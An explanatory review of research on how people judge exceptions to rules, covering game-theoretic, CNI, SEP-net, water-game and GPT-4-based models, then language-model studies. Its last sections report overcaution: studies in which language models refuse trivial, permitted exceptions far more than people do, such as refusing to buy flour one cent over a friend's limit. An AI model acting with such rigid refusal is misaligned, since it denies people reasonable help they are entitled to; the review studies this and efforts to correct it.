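In *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, White, Bhui and colleagues (2024) used game theory to work out when people in a line would agree to an exception. They showed American adults cartoons of children lining up for a snack. In one, a girl who already has her snack wants to go to the front for a napkin. Participants said whether this was OK, how bad it would be for the child to wait, and how often such a situation arises.

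A selfish person has no reason to let anyone in if they will never wait in line again. But people who wait in line often may do better by letting urgent cases through, since they will sometimes be the urgent case themselves. *Cutting in Line*, the game-theoretic study of queues, shows that such an arrangement can be stable if

δ / (1 − δ) ≥ [*c*L / (*c*H − *c*L)] × 1 / [α(1 − α)].

- δ is how much people care about the next time they wait in line compared with this time. It is 0 if they don't care at all and approaches 1 if they care equally.
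- *c*H is what each minute of waiting costs someone in urgent need, and *c*L is what it costs everyone else.
- α is the share of people in urgent need.

A few invented values show what this means.

| Share in urgent need | Cost of waiting for urgent cases, compared with others | Smallest δ that makes the exception stable |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 times as high | 0.50 |
| 50% | Twice as high | 0.80 |
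| 5% | 5 times as high | 0.84 |
| 95% | 5 times as high | 0.84 |
| 5% | 50 times as high | 0.30 |

The exception is easier to accept when the need is more urgent. It is harder to accept when almost everyone is in urgent need, because people would constantly have to let others in, or when almost nobody is, because they couldn't expect to benefit from it themselves.

White and colleagues also considered the line's function, which they summed up as "if you pay the cost of waiting, you should get the reward". Cutting in to get a snack defeats this function, but cutting in just for a napkin doesn't. In the second study, some children had already waited. One had reached the front and received a bag of cookies, half of them crushed. Another had left halfway through the line to play with toys. The researchers recorded how much of the waiting each child had done and how much of the snack the child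 had received.

The full models' predictions correlated above 0.9 with the average judgments in both studies, which had 48 and 200 participants after attention checks. To see which parts of the model were necessary, White and colleagues compared versions using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better. These are the scores from the first study:

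| Model | Score |
|---|---:|
| Stable exception only | 0.9 |
| Function of the line only | −12.5 |
| Both | −21.2 |
| Linear regression using the same ratings | −16.1 |

The function of the line explained the judgments much better than the game theory did, although combining them worked best. The second study confirmed that participants cared how long a child had waited and how much the child had received. But every version that White and colleagues compared in that study included the ratings of urgency and frequency, so it can't show whether those ratings were needed.

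Neither study can distinguish virtual bargaining from universalization. White and colleagues used the same condition to represent both, because people might reach it by imagining a negotiation or by imagining that everyone in urgent need cut in. They also fitted average responses, though they noted that individual participants answered very differently.

### Where the methods disagree

Bargaining and universalization can give opposite answers about rare needs. Suppose someone has an unusual illness and can't stand for long. Few people would ask for the same exception, so universalization favors letting them go first. But self-interested people who know they will never have the illness gain nothing from agreeing. In the formula, a smaller α makes the exception harder to sustain, as it would be in bargaining, so the formula is a poor stand-in for universalization when the need is rare.

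The two methods also give different results for the unreasonable neighbor. He would refuse to let Hank paint his house, so no bargain is possible. But if everyone who received such an offer accepted it and shared the money, very few houses would change color and most of their owners would be pleased.

Thinking about a rule's function can lead to a different answer. Levine, Chater and colleagues compare a customer who received the wrong coffee with one who is in a big hurry. Skipping the line might benefit both equally, but only the first has already waited and so has a claim based on what the line is for. This explains why people might send the hurried customer to the back, but not why most of Awad and colleagues' participants would let a passenger who was about to miss a flight go first, since that passenger hadn't waited either. Urgency seems to have mattered more to them in that case than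 the function of the line.

### Saving imagined agreement for when it matters

Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that people imagine negotiations selectively because doing so takes effort. For most decisions, people apply a rule or remember what people agreed to in a similar case. When the rule seems inadequate, they imagine a negotiation or actually hold one. The researchers expect this more often when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. Self-interest can also prompt it. If two colleagues want the same vacant office, the one with less seniority has more reason to question a rule that favors seniority.

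Suppose working out what everyone would agree to takes a minute, and the rule gives the wrong answer in one case out of 100. Doing this every time is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is worse than losing 100 minutes. But nobody can be sure that the rule is wrong in a particular case without doing the work they hoped to avoid. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and suggest that people may use how strange a case is as a cue.

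Levine, Franklin and colleagues applied the proposal to AI in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025). They argue that we can rarely determine what people would agree to under ideal conditions, so AI systems should use approximations that are somewhat less accurate but take less effort. Because this is a claim about how machines ought to decide, experiments showing that people reason this way wouldn't be enough to establish it.

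There is little direct evidence that people put more effort into working out what everyone would agree to when the stakes are higher. Participants approved more often when the stranger offered Hank more money, but a larger offer also makes it easier to satisfy the neighbor. Researchers could instead multiply both the offer and the damage by 100, which would raise the stakes but leave an agreement about as easy to reach. If people adjust their effort to the stakes, they should then take longer to answer and rely less on the rule.

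In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the proposal. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) objects that mental capacity alone doesn't determine how people judge, partly because they keep relying on habitual responses and prefer some kinds of judgment to others. If so, someone with plenty of time and a lot at stake might still stick to the rule. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory has difficulty explaining moral judgments about animals and future generations. He also thinks that rule-based and outcome-based theories can explain more than Levine, Chater and colleagues allow.

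Other critics doubt that a rational bargain is always moral. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two outcomes that bargaining theory treats as rational. Over 80% called one of them immoral, and "immoral" was also the most common answer for the other. Levine, Chater and colleagues had already acknowledged that a worker with no better option may agree to terrible conditions, and that many people would still think the employer was doing something wrong.

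In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar conclude that the theory needs standards of fairness beyond self-interest, especially when one side has more power. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues use the commentaries to revise their theory. Their original paper had suggested that people might agree to protect the weak if they didn't know what position they would hold, which would explain why nearly everyone lets the diabetic customer go first. But people who know they don't have diabetes would have to set that knowledge aside before bargaining, and their willingness to do so looks more like a commitment to fairness than a result of the bargain.

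## Computational models of exception judgments, from the late 2010s

Virtual bargaining predicts that more people will let Hank paint his neighbor's mailbox if the stranger offers him more money, but it doesn't predict whether 30% or 60% will. A computational model takes a description of a case and calculates what share of people will accept the violation, as White and colleagues' models did for children lining up for a snack. Researchers usually set some of a model's values by fitting them to answers they have already collected, and a model with enough adjustable values can fit almost anything. A close match is therefore better evidence for a model if the researchers adjusted few values or tested it on new cases.

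### Consequences, norms and inaction

A single moral dilemma reveals little about why people answer as they do. Someone who refuses to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five workers may be following a rule against killing, but may also care little about the workers or just prefer to do nothing. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model to separate these influences. Its three parameters, each between 0 and 1, measure sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I).

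To estimate them, researchers need four versions of a dilemma. Suppose a new drug will cure some patients and kill others. In two versions, a doctor decides whether to give the drug, and a norm against killing forbids giving it. In the other two, a colleague is about to give the drug and the doctor can step in, which the researchers assume the norm requires. In each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

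The model assumes that people go by the consequences with probability C. Otherwise they follow the norm with probability N. If neither settles the matter, they do nothing with probability I and act with probability 1 − I. When a norm forbids an act whose benefits exceed its costs, there are thus two ways to end up acting. A person may go by the consequences, which has probability C. Or neither the consequences nor the norm may settle the matter and the person may act anyway, which has probability (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The total chance of acting is

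C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

If C is 0.2, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.36. The same values give these chances of acting in all four versions:

| | Benefits exceed costs | Costs exceed benefits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Norm forbids acting | 36% | 16% |
| Norm requires acting | 76% | 56% |

Researchers calculate the parameters from the percentages. The 20-point gap between the columns is C, so C is 0.2. The 40-point gap between the rows is (1 − C)N, or 0.8N, so N is 0.5. The 16% is 0.4 × (1 − I), so I is 0.6.

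They couldn't have done this from the 36% alone, because someone with C = 0, N = 0.1 and I = 0.6 would also act 36% of the time in that version, despite ignoring the consequences and hardly caring about the norm. Gawronski and colleagues used the model in eight studies of how gender, mental load, the wording of the question and psychopathy affect people's answers.

Critics have questioned whether the model can distinguish respect for a norm from a preference for inaction. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* points out that people often take the "do" in "do no harm" to mean acting or directly causing harm. A doctor who understands the norm this way must not give a deadly drug, but she needn't stop a colleague from giving it. If she never acts in any of the four versions, the model assigns her N = 0 and I = 1, which means it registers no respect for norms even though she follows a strict one.

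Gawronski and his colleagues defended the model, arguing that traditional dilemmas mix up several influences that it separates. They also said that their dilemmas were realistic because they were based on real cases. The first argument is a good reason to use all four versions, but it doesn't help if participants and researchers disagree about what the norm requires. Researchers could find out how common such disagreements are by asking participants.

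The order of the steps is another assumption. A reversed model, in which people consult the norm first and consider the consequences only if the norm doesn't settle the matter, gives exactly the same four percentages with N = 0.4, C = 0.33 and I = 0.6. Even a perfect fit therefore can't show which people consider first. It does test whether consequences make the same difference in each row of the table, as both versions imply. If the gap were 20 points in one row and 50 in the other, both would be wrong.

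The CNI model is less useful for predicting exceptions. It doesn't distinguish among forbidden acts whose benefits outweigh their harms, so it can't explain why more people let a customer skip the line for a spoon than for a glass of water.

### Ratings that vote

The model that Awad and colleagues built for their deli, bathroom and airport scenarios does distinguish the spoon from the water. They started from conditional preference networks, which computer scientists use to represent preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring red wine to white if there is meat for dinner. Their own version, called a SEP-net, has three kinds of variables:

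- Scenario variables describe the case, such as the place and the reason for cutting in.
- Evaluation variables are a person's ratings of the case, such as how much worse off the last person in line would be.
- The preference variable is the person's answer to whether cutting in is OK.

The place can affect the answer directly or through the ratings. Awad and colleagues interpret the direct link as fast, rule-based thinking and the link through the ratings as slower deliberation. They didn't measure response times, so this interpretation is a hypothesis.

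The simpler of the model's two versions, which Awad and colleagues call SEP-Table, sorts each kind of rating into four groups from lowest to highest. For example, to predict a participant's answer about the dropped spoon in the deli, the model starts with the ratings that participant gave the case. If their rating for the last person in line falls in the second group, the model looks up other participants whose same rating for the spoon case fell in that group. If most of them said yes, the rating counts as a vote for yes.

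The model counts six ratings as votes in this way, leaving out only the rating of the benefit to the person cutting in, which had little connection with the answers. If four votes are for yes and two are for no, the model predicts a yes. If the vote is tied, it predicts whichever answer was more common for that place.

Awad and colleagues trained the model on four-fifths of the answers and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every answer once. They did the same with standard machine-learning methods. The results come from their 2025 summary:

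| Method | Correct predictions | Training time in seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% | 0.02 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees, each correcting earlier ones) | 78.7% | 0.11 |
| SEP-SVM (a trained classifier for each rating) | 78.3% | 0.26 |
| Random forest (many independent decision trees) | 76.5% | 0.30 |
| Vorace (100 neural networks) | 71.7% | 182 |
| Support vector machine (one trained classifier) | 71.2% | 6.2 |

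The model only ties with XGBoost on accuracy, although the summary describes it as outperforming standard machine learning. It leads by 0.2 points on another measure, the F1 score, but scores varied by about 4 points between rounds of testing. Awad and colleagues ran the other methods with their default settings, and some might have done better after tuning. The model's advantages are that it trains quickly and that anyone can check which ratings counted as votes for an answer.

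Always guessing the most common answer to each scenario, without using the ratings, might work nearly as well as the model. This simpler method would be right about 75% of the time, based on the approval rates for 13 of the 25 scenarios. The other 12 could change this figure, but the ratings apparently improve the predictions by only a few percentage points. Most of the model's success probably comes from data on how other people answered the same question.

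The model also can't handle a new reason for cutting in line, such as wanting a napkin, because it has no earlier answers about that reason to look up.

### Cutting in line for water

To get judgments about unfamiliar cases, Kwon and colleagues made a video game in which eight characters fetch water and carry it to barrels. The characters earn more the faster they finish. Only one character can use a well at a time, but several can often use a stream at once. The characters start in a line in front of the water, and participants watch a video in which at least one leaves the line and heads straight for the water.

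In the first of three studies published in 2022, 58 participants watched 21 videos and judged whether it was morally acceptable for a particular character to leave a line. On some of the videos' maps, such as one with a single well, the characters would get in each other's way if they all left the line, while on others, such as one with a long stream, they could all leave without trouble. The table shows how often participants found it acceptable for the character to leave.

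| Who left the line | Maps where a line was needed | Maps where no line was needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only that character | 28% | 89% |
| Three or four characters | 57% | 97% |
| All eight | 72% | 95% |

No participant rejected every case, so nobody was applying an absolute rule against leaving the line. The gap between the two kinds of map remained after the researchers accounted for how much time the group had lost. More surprisingly, 28% of judgments still went against the character when all eight had left and there was no line to stand in. Participants may have held each character partly responsible for the line's collapse.

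Participants might have worried that one character leaving would tempt others to follow. In the second study, Kwon and colleagues ruled this out by telling 60 participants that everyone else had chosen in advance whether to stay. They also made sure that the group took equally long in every video. Still, only 20% of participants found it acceptable to leave the line for a well, compared with 72% for a stream.

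This study used only two maps, and they differ in another way. A character who walks to a free stretch of stream takes nobody's place, so participants may have thought he hadn't cut in. They could then have followed a simple rule against pushing ahead of others, without considering what would happen if everyone left.

The third study used 13 maps, including some where it was hard to tell whether everyone could leave without trouble. One group judged the character who left. Another group rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if they all felt free to leave. The average judgments and ratings were closely correlated (.84). Unlike in the deli scenario, nobody gave both answers, so participants couldn't have adjusted one to fit the other.

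### Simulating what happens if everyone leaves

In 2023, Kwon and colleagues used the map itself to calculate the effects of leaving the line. For each of 39 maps, they compared what happened when everyone stayed in line, when one character left, and when all eight were free to leave. They simulated the last case on a computer, with each character planning the shortest route to the water at every step and treating the others as obstacles. A little randomness kept the characters from blocking each other forever. The researchers set the amount of randomness based on how efficiently the characters fetched water, without using anyone's moral judgments.

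An invented example with three characters shows what they calculated. The numbers are the steps each character needs to finish.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone stays in line | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Only Cal leaves | 10 | 26 | 16 | 52 |
| Everyone feels free to leave | 25 | 30 | 35 | 90 |

Most of the measures divide by the time the last character needs when everyone stays (30 steps here), so that easy and difficult maps can be compared.

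- Welfare is the total time the group saves when Cal leaves: (60 − 52)/30 = 0.27.
- Delay, which Kwon and colleagues call cardinal harm, adds up the extra time of everyone who finishes later. Only Ben does, so it is 6/30 = 0.2.
- Lost places, or ordinal harm, counts how many positions people drop among those using the same water source. Ben goes from second to third, so it is 1.
- Inequality is the change in the gap between the first and last to finish. The gap shrinks from 20 steps to 16, which gives −4/30 = −0.13.
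- Universalizability is the total time the group saves if everyone feels free to leave: (60 − 90)/30 = −1.

Cal's departure saves the group time and makes the result more equal, but the group would lose a lot of time if everyone did the same.

To test how well these measures matched people's opinions, the researchers asked 49 participants to rate the character who left on a scale from −50 (completely unacceptable) to 50 (completely acceptable). They then fitted a linear regression, which is a weighted sum of the measures, to the average rating for each map, and repeated this with one measure removed at a time. The last column shows the Akaike information criterion, which decreases with a closer fit and increases with each extra measure, so lower is better.

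| Measures in the model | Correlation with ratings | Akaike criterion |
|---|---:|---:|
| All five | .89 | 314.3 |
| All except delay | .88 | 316.5 |
| All except inequality | .87 | 318.0 |
| All except welfare | .85 | 322.7 |
| All except universalizability | .84 | 326.2 |
| All except lost places | .83 | 328.1 |

The full model fits best, and removing universalizability worsens the fit more than removing welfare does. The consequences of everyone leaving therefore help predict the ratings even when the model already includes the actual outcomes. This is stronger evidence than the deli ratings provided, because the measure comes from the map rather than from participants' opinions.

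The weights are harder to interpret. Kwon and colleagues write that all five measures are statistically significant, but their own figures show that delay isn't. In the full model, a larger gap between the first and last to finish goes with more approval. This is more likely because the measures overlap than because people like inequality. Ben's delay, for example, also reduces welfare and moves him back a place. When measures overlap, a regression can predict well without showing how much people care about each one.

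The results also don't show whether people who imagine everyone leaving are thinking about the group as a whole or about those who would lose out. A version of the model that counted only the delays in the imagined world fitted almost as well as one that counted total time (315.8 against 314.3).

Another 50 participants rated how everyone would fare if all felt free to leave, and their average ratings matched the simulation well (a correlation of .84). But ratings for the same map varied with what happened to the one character who left. Participants may have started from what they had just seen instead of imagining the whole scene afresh. The simulation also overstates collisions, since real people would anticipate each other's movements.

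Participants also differed in which factors predicted their ratings. When Kwon and colleagues fitted the model to each person's ratings, universalizability was a significant predictor for 64% of participants, lost places for 59% and welfare for 51%. An average that combines all three predictors may describe few individuals.

### Turning stories into numbers

None of these models can take text as input, so someone has to convert the case of the dropped spoon at the deli into numbers before the water-game model can be applied to it. In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) used GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, for this step and left the final calculation to a model with explicit variables.

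They used 148 scenarios that researchers had already put to human participants. Some involved Hank and his neighbor's property, and others waiting in line. The rest concerned a summer camp that forbids children to cannonball into the pool, because the splashing would ruin the art in a nearby tent. In one of these, a child cannonballs into the water to escape a bee.

Kwon and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the work. In one, GPT-4 named the features that seemed morally important, such as a threat to Hank's son, and gave each a value. A linear regression then combined the values to match human judgments. In another, the features came from earlier psychological studies, but GPT-4 still supplied the values and a regression combined them. In the third, the values went into an existing psychological model where there was one. For Hank, it was

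*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × cost))),

where *p* is the predicted chance that a person approves, the offer is what the stranger pays, and the cost is what it would take to undo the damage. The parameter β sets how much the cost counts against the offer, and γ sets how sharply approval changes. Suppose β is 2 and γ is 0.5 for every thousand dollars. If the stranger offers $10,000 and the damage costs $3,000 to undo, the exponent is −0.5 × (10 − 6) = −2 and *p* is 88%. If the damage costs $7,000, *p* falls to 12%.

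This formula predicts that approval approaches 100% as the offer grows. It therefore cannot represent someone who would refuse however large the offer, although many participants in the original experiment rejected every request they read.

The third method used Awad and colleagues' network for scenarios about lines. Nobody had yet built a psychological model for the pool scenarios, so Kwon and colleagues used a regression there too. The table compares these methods with GPT-4 alone and with a model that used human ratings of the features. The average error is the average difference between the predicted and actual share of people who approved.

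| Method | Correct yes-or-no predictions | Average error in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 alone | 84.3% | 29 |
| GPT-4 chooses and rates the features | 83.3% | 10 |
| GPT-4 rates features from psychology | 84.1% | 10 |
| GPT-4 rates features for an existing model | 84.1% | 11 |
| People rate features for an existing model | 88.1% | 8 |

The combined methods were no better than GPT-4 alone at predicting whether most people would approve, but they predicted the percentage who approved much more accurately. GPT-4 may have given confident answers in cases that divided people. However, the comparison favors the combined methods because Kwon and colleagues fitted the regressions to human judgments. The researchers don't describe testing the regressions on new scenarios, so part of the improvement may come from testing them on the same judgments used to fit them.

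In their 2023 workshop paper of the same title, Kwon and colleagues reported that their approach improved on the previous best F1 score by 20 points. Most of this improvement came from using a newer language model. The previous best, based on an older model, was 64.5, while GPT-4 alone scored 83.2 and the best combined methods scored 84.3. GPT-4 is now old as well, so the comparison is little evidence of how much a structured model would add to a current one.

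### When accurate estimates make worse predictions

Kwon and colleagues also tried a case with no established rule. People in a fishing village can switch to a powerful new hook. A few of them can do so safely, but if too many switch, the fish will die out. For this they used an existing model of universalization,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β)).

U(0) is how well the village does if nobody switches, and U(n) is how well it does if all *n* interested people switch. The parameter τ sets how strongly the difference between them affects approval, and β sets the level of approval when there is no difference. One person's hook does the same damage however many others are interested, but as more people become interested, U(n) eventually falls and the model predicts less approval.

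With GPT-4's estimates, the formula predicted the majority's answer every time, with an average error of 13 points. With human estimates, its average error fell to 6 points. GPT-4 on its own predicted the majority's answer only half the time, with an average error of 44 points.

GPT-4's estimates were more accurate than people's, in that they followed the numbers in the story. According to the story, nothing goes badly wrong until the number of new hooks reaches a threshold, but people expected the village to do worse as the number approached it. They also tended to overestimate what it would cost to repair Hank's damage. A model of human judgment apparently has to reproduce these errors, because people judge the case as they imagine it.

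Participants may also have had a good reason to worry before the number of hooks reached the stated limit. In a real village, nobody knows exactly how many hooks the fish can survive, so it makes sense to stop short of the limit. Participants may have allowed for this uncertainty, while GPT-4's answers may have been based only on the stated numbers.

### Predicting judgments about a new rule

Ideally, a model would predict judgments about a rule that wasn't used to build it. The table lists what each approach takes from people's existing judgments and what researchers would need in order to apply it to another rule.

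| Approach | Fitted to people's judgments | Needed for another rule |
|---|---|---|
| CNI model | C, N and I | Four versions of a suitable dilemma |
| SEP-net | The usual answer for each reason and level of rating | Ratings and judgments for every new case |
| Water game | The weights of the five measures | A simulation of people breaking the new rule |
| GPT-4 with a structured model | The weights or the formula's parameters | Relevant features and either new judgments or an existing formula |

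Kwon and colleagues tested the combination with GPT-4 on a new kind of case, the fishing story, but they used a formula that researchers had already developed for that story. The result shows that GPT-4 can supply suitable inputs, but not that a model fitted to one rule can predict judgments about another.

The water-game model seems the most promising for such a test because it relies mostly on a simulation that uses no moral judgments. Researchers could simulate drivers using the shoulder of a highway in a traffic jam, keep the weights from the water game, and predict how many people would accept one driver using the shoulder. If the predictions were wrong, they could try new weights. If that fixed the predictions, people may consider the same factors for both rules but weigh them differently.

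Even a successful prediction wouldn't prove that people imagine everyone breaking the rule. Participants watching the water game might look for a bottleneck instead, which would often lead to the same answer as the simulation. Kwon and colleagues included maps with several water sources behind a narrow entrance, so counting the sources wouldn't be enough, but noticing the entrance might be. Response times could help distinguish these possibilities, as they did in the drift diffusion studies of letter and purpose. If people trace the routes of all eight characters, adding characters should slow them down, even if the bottleneck is equally obvious.

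Fixed weights may be a mistake in any case. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) varied the stakes in two moral dilemmas. As the stakes rose, people relied less on a general rule and more on effortful reasoning. A model fitted to disputes over a place in line could therefore underestimate how carefully people think when someone's life depends on the exception.

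## Language models and exceptions to rules, from 2022

Kwon and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the features of a case and usually relied on a formula for the judgment. Other researchers have asked language models to judge exceptions directly. Early studies tested whether models could predict which exceptions people accept, and later ones examined what models do when they have to apply a rule, for example as a customer service agent.

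In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) assembled MoralExceptQA, the set of 148 vignettes that Kwon and colleagues later used. Of these, 66 are about cutting in line, 54 are about Hank and his neighbor's property, and 28 are about the ban on cannonballs at a summer camp, a rule the researchers invented.

### A rule against cannonballs

The children at the camp like to cannonball into the pool, jumping in with their knees to their chest. This makes a big splash and a lot of noise, but nobody minds until the camp moves its art tent next to the pool. Some of the 149 American participants read that the camp then banned cannonballs because the splashes ruined the children's art. The others read that the camp banned them because the noise distracted the children in the tent. All participants judged the same 14 situations.

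The ban is the same in both versions, but its purpose differs. If a girl is so small that she makes no loud sound but still makes a big splash, she defeats the purpose of protecting the art but not that of keeping the tent quiet. In other situations, something else matters more than the purpose, as when a bee is attacking a child or a camper who can't swim is in the deep end. Like the stories about Hank, the invented rule keeps participants from relying on memory.

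### What the labels leave out

Jin and colleagues gave each vignette a yes-or-no label, depending on whether people tended to accept breaking the rule. They labeled 58 of the 148 acceptable: half of the cases about lines, half of those about the pool, and 11 of the 54 about property. The labels don't show how divided people were, so a model gets the same credit for predicting a narrow majority as for predicting that nearly everyone would let the diabetic customer go first.

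The scoring of the pool cases is also a problem, because a case that everyone judged "definitely not OK" would score 25% rather than zero. Participants chose between "definitely OK", "maybe OK", "maybe not OK" and "definitely not OK", which the researchers counted as 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 before averaging.

The paper reports two of these averages as percentages of "yes" answers from 60 responses: 31.67% for the small girl with the big splash, and 70.27% for the child escaping a bee when the rule is about noise. But 60 such answers can't average 70.27%. Both figures fit if 75 people read about splashes and 74 about noise, which adds up to the 149 participants, so the "60" is probably a mistake. If unanimous firm rejection counted as zero, the figures would be 9% and 60%. The paper doesn't give the cutoff for calling a case acceptable. If it was 50%, some cases could have been called acceptable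 even though most people leaned against them.

### Questions before an answer

Jin and colleagues tested several models, including OpenAI's InstructGPT and Delphi, which its developers had trained on 1.7 million moral judgments. They also tried a method they call MoralCoT, short for "moral chain of thought", which takes InstructGPT through a series of questions before asking for a verdict:

- Does the action violate any rule?
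- What is the reason for the rule?
- Who is affected?
- Who will be worse off, and by how much?
- Who will be better off, and by how much?
- Do the benefits of breaking the rule outweigh the costs?

Each prompt includes the model's earlier answers, and the model's final output is a judgment of whether the action was OK. The researchers based the method on contractualist theories, but none of the questions is about what the people affected would agree to. They cover the rule's purpose and then outcomes, so a good result wouldn't specifically support agreement-based reasoning.

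The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of cases with that label that the model finds. F1 for each label is 2PR/(P + R), and the main score is the average across both labels, weighted by the number of cases with each.

A model that always answers "not OK" would find all 90 unacceptable cases, so its recall for that label would be 1, but its precision would be only 90/148, or 0.61. Its F1 would be 0.76 for "not OK" and zero for "OK", for a weighted average of 0.46. This is lower than its accuracy of 61% because the model never allows an exception.

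| Method | F1 | Correct answers | Errors that were too strict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always "not OK" | 46.0 | 60.8% | 100% |
| InstructGPT | 53.9 | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| Delphi++ (Delphi with extra training data) | 58.3 | 62.2% | 76.8% |
| MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1% | 67.0% |

MoralCoT beat the next-best model by 6.2 F1 points, but it got only about eight more cases right than always refusing would have. Its F1 also varied by about 5 points across four wordings of the prompt. Most of its improvement over InstructGPT came from cases about cutting in line, where F1 rose from 42 to 62. On the invented rule, F1 rose only from 50 to 54.

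The researchers also examined InstructGPT's errors. When they asked it to explain its verdicts, 79% of the explanations cited the rule without mentioning the special circumstances. For example, it rejected a cannonball on a day when rain had already ruined the art, because the rule still applied. It also estimated costs poorly. It put the cost of letting someone paint a mailbox blue at $1, while people's average answer was $800.

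These results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 alone did much better on the same cases in the study by Kwon and colleagues. Part of the improvement could be due to memorization, because some of the stories about Hank had been in print since 2018.

### One cent over the limit

A model that predicts human judgments well may still decide differently when it has to act. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, put the same ten decisions to 303 Americans and 13 models. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, were:

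- OpenAI's o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5
- Meta's Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout

In one decision, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs more than that. Each decision had six versions, and in this one the price of the flour ranged from $10.01 to $25. Each person saw one version of every decision, so about 50 people judged each version.

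| Exception | People who would make it |
|---|---:|
| Buy the flour for $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Run a red light on an empty road to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Give immediate food stamps to a family $1 over the income limit | 79.1% |
| Accept the return of a shirt that arrived torn, when shirts must be in their original condition | 72.7% |
| Deliver a pizza 0.01 miles beyond the ten-mile limit | 59.6% |
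| Deliver a pizza 15 miles beyond the limit | 9.4% |

In many of the 60 versions, the models refused nearly every time, however small the breach. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 versions, the Claude models in 58, the Llama models in 55, and the Gemini models in 48.

People were lenient about some things but not others. GPT-4o's refusal rate differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points. If GPT-4o had refused every time, that gap would mean people refused about 57% of the time. The main difference between people and the models was that people cared how large the breach was.

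The average difference arose partly because DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' answers where possible, so a model usually gave the same answer each time. Even a model that always sided with the majority would differ from people by 40 points on the pizza just outside the limit, because people were divided. This doesn't explain the difference on the flour, where a model that refused disagreed with more than nine people in ten.

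### Trying to make models more flexible

The researchers first told four of the models to use a particular ethical framework, such as consequentialism or deontology, but this barely helped. GPT-4o still refused to buy the flour for $10.01. Under consequentialism, it argued that spending the extra cent might upset the friend, and under deontology, it argued that it had a duty to follow the friend's instruction.

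Asking a model to reason step by step reduced the average gap from 45.3 to 40.6 points. The number of versions with a significant difference also fell, from 60 to 51. But the researchers collected only ten answers per version this time, instead of up to 1,000, and smaller samples make differences harder to detect.

Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples) worked much better. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers to one of the decisions, with or without the reasons people gave. They also tested copies on decisions left out of their training. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's.

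| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with reasons | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with reasons, tested on other decisions | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models may need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The GPT-4o results support this, since training on 50 answers with reasons helped more than training on 303 without, but the Gemini results do not. OpenAI's system rejected the training data for at least half of the ten decisions, apparently for breaching its usage policies, so the GPT-4o results cover only four or five.

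The improvement on other decisions is more striking, but the models could have simply learned to say yes more often. To check this, the researchers compared the models' refusal rates with people's, using both the real sizes of the breaches and shuffled ones. The rates matched much better with the real sizes, so the models had also become more sensitive to the size of a breach.

Randomness may still account for some of the improvement, but it can't account for all of it. The researchers ran the trained models with the normal amount of randomness, and a model whose answers vary between yes and no will automatically come closer to a divided group of people. But models trained on yes-or-no answers remained more lenient than untrained ones when the researchers turned the randomness off.

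### Testing models on letter and purpose

The models' strictness might suggest that they don't understand what rules are for. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested this with the two-by-two design from the studies of letter and purpose.

The original stories were online, so a model might have memorized them along with people's answers. The researchers therefore wrote matching stories after the models' training data ended. In a new version of the restaurant story, one customer has a squawking parrot, which is not a dog but is as disruptive as a noisy one. The researchers compared the answers of 115 people with those of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2.

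Both the letter and the purpose of a rule affected all four models' judgments, in the old stories and the new ones. Agreement that someone had broken the rule was rated on a seven-point scale, and the table shows how much it rose when the person violated the rule's letter.

| | Old stories | New stories |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Models | 3.1 to 4.2 | 2.6 to 3.5 |

Nunes and colleagues had expected the old and new stories to produce the same results. Instead, people gave slightly less weight to the letter of the rule in the new stories, and so did every model. Memorized answers can't explain why the models shifted in the same direction as people, because the models had never seen the new stories. The evidence is weaker because the shift among people was small and only just statistically significant.

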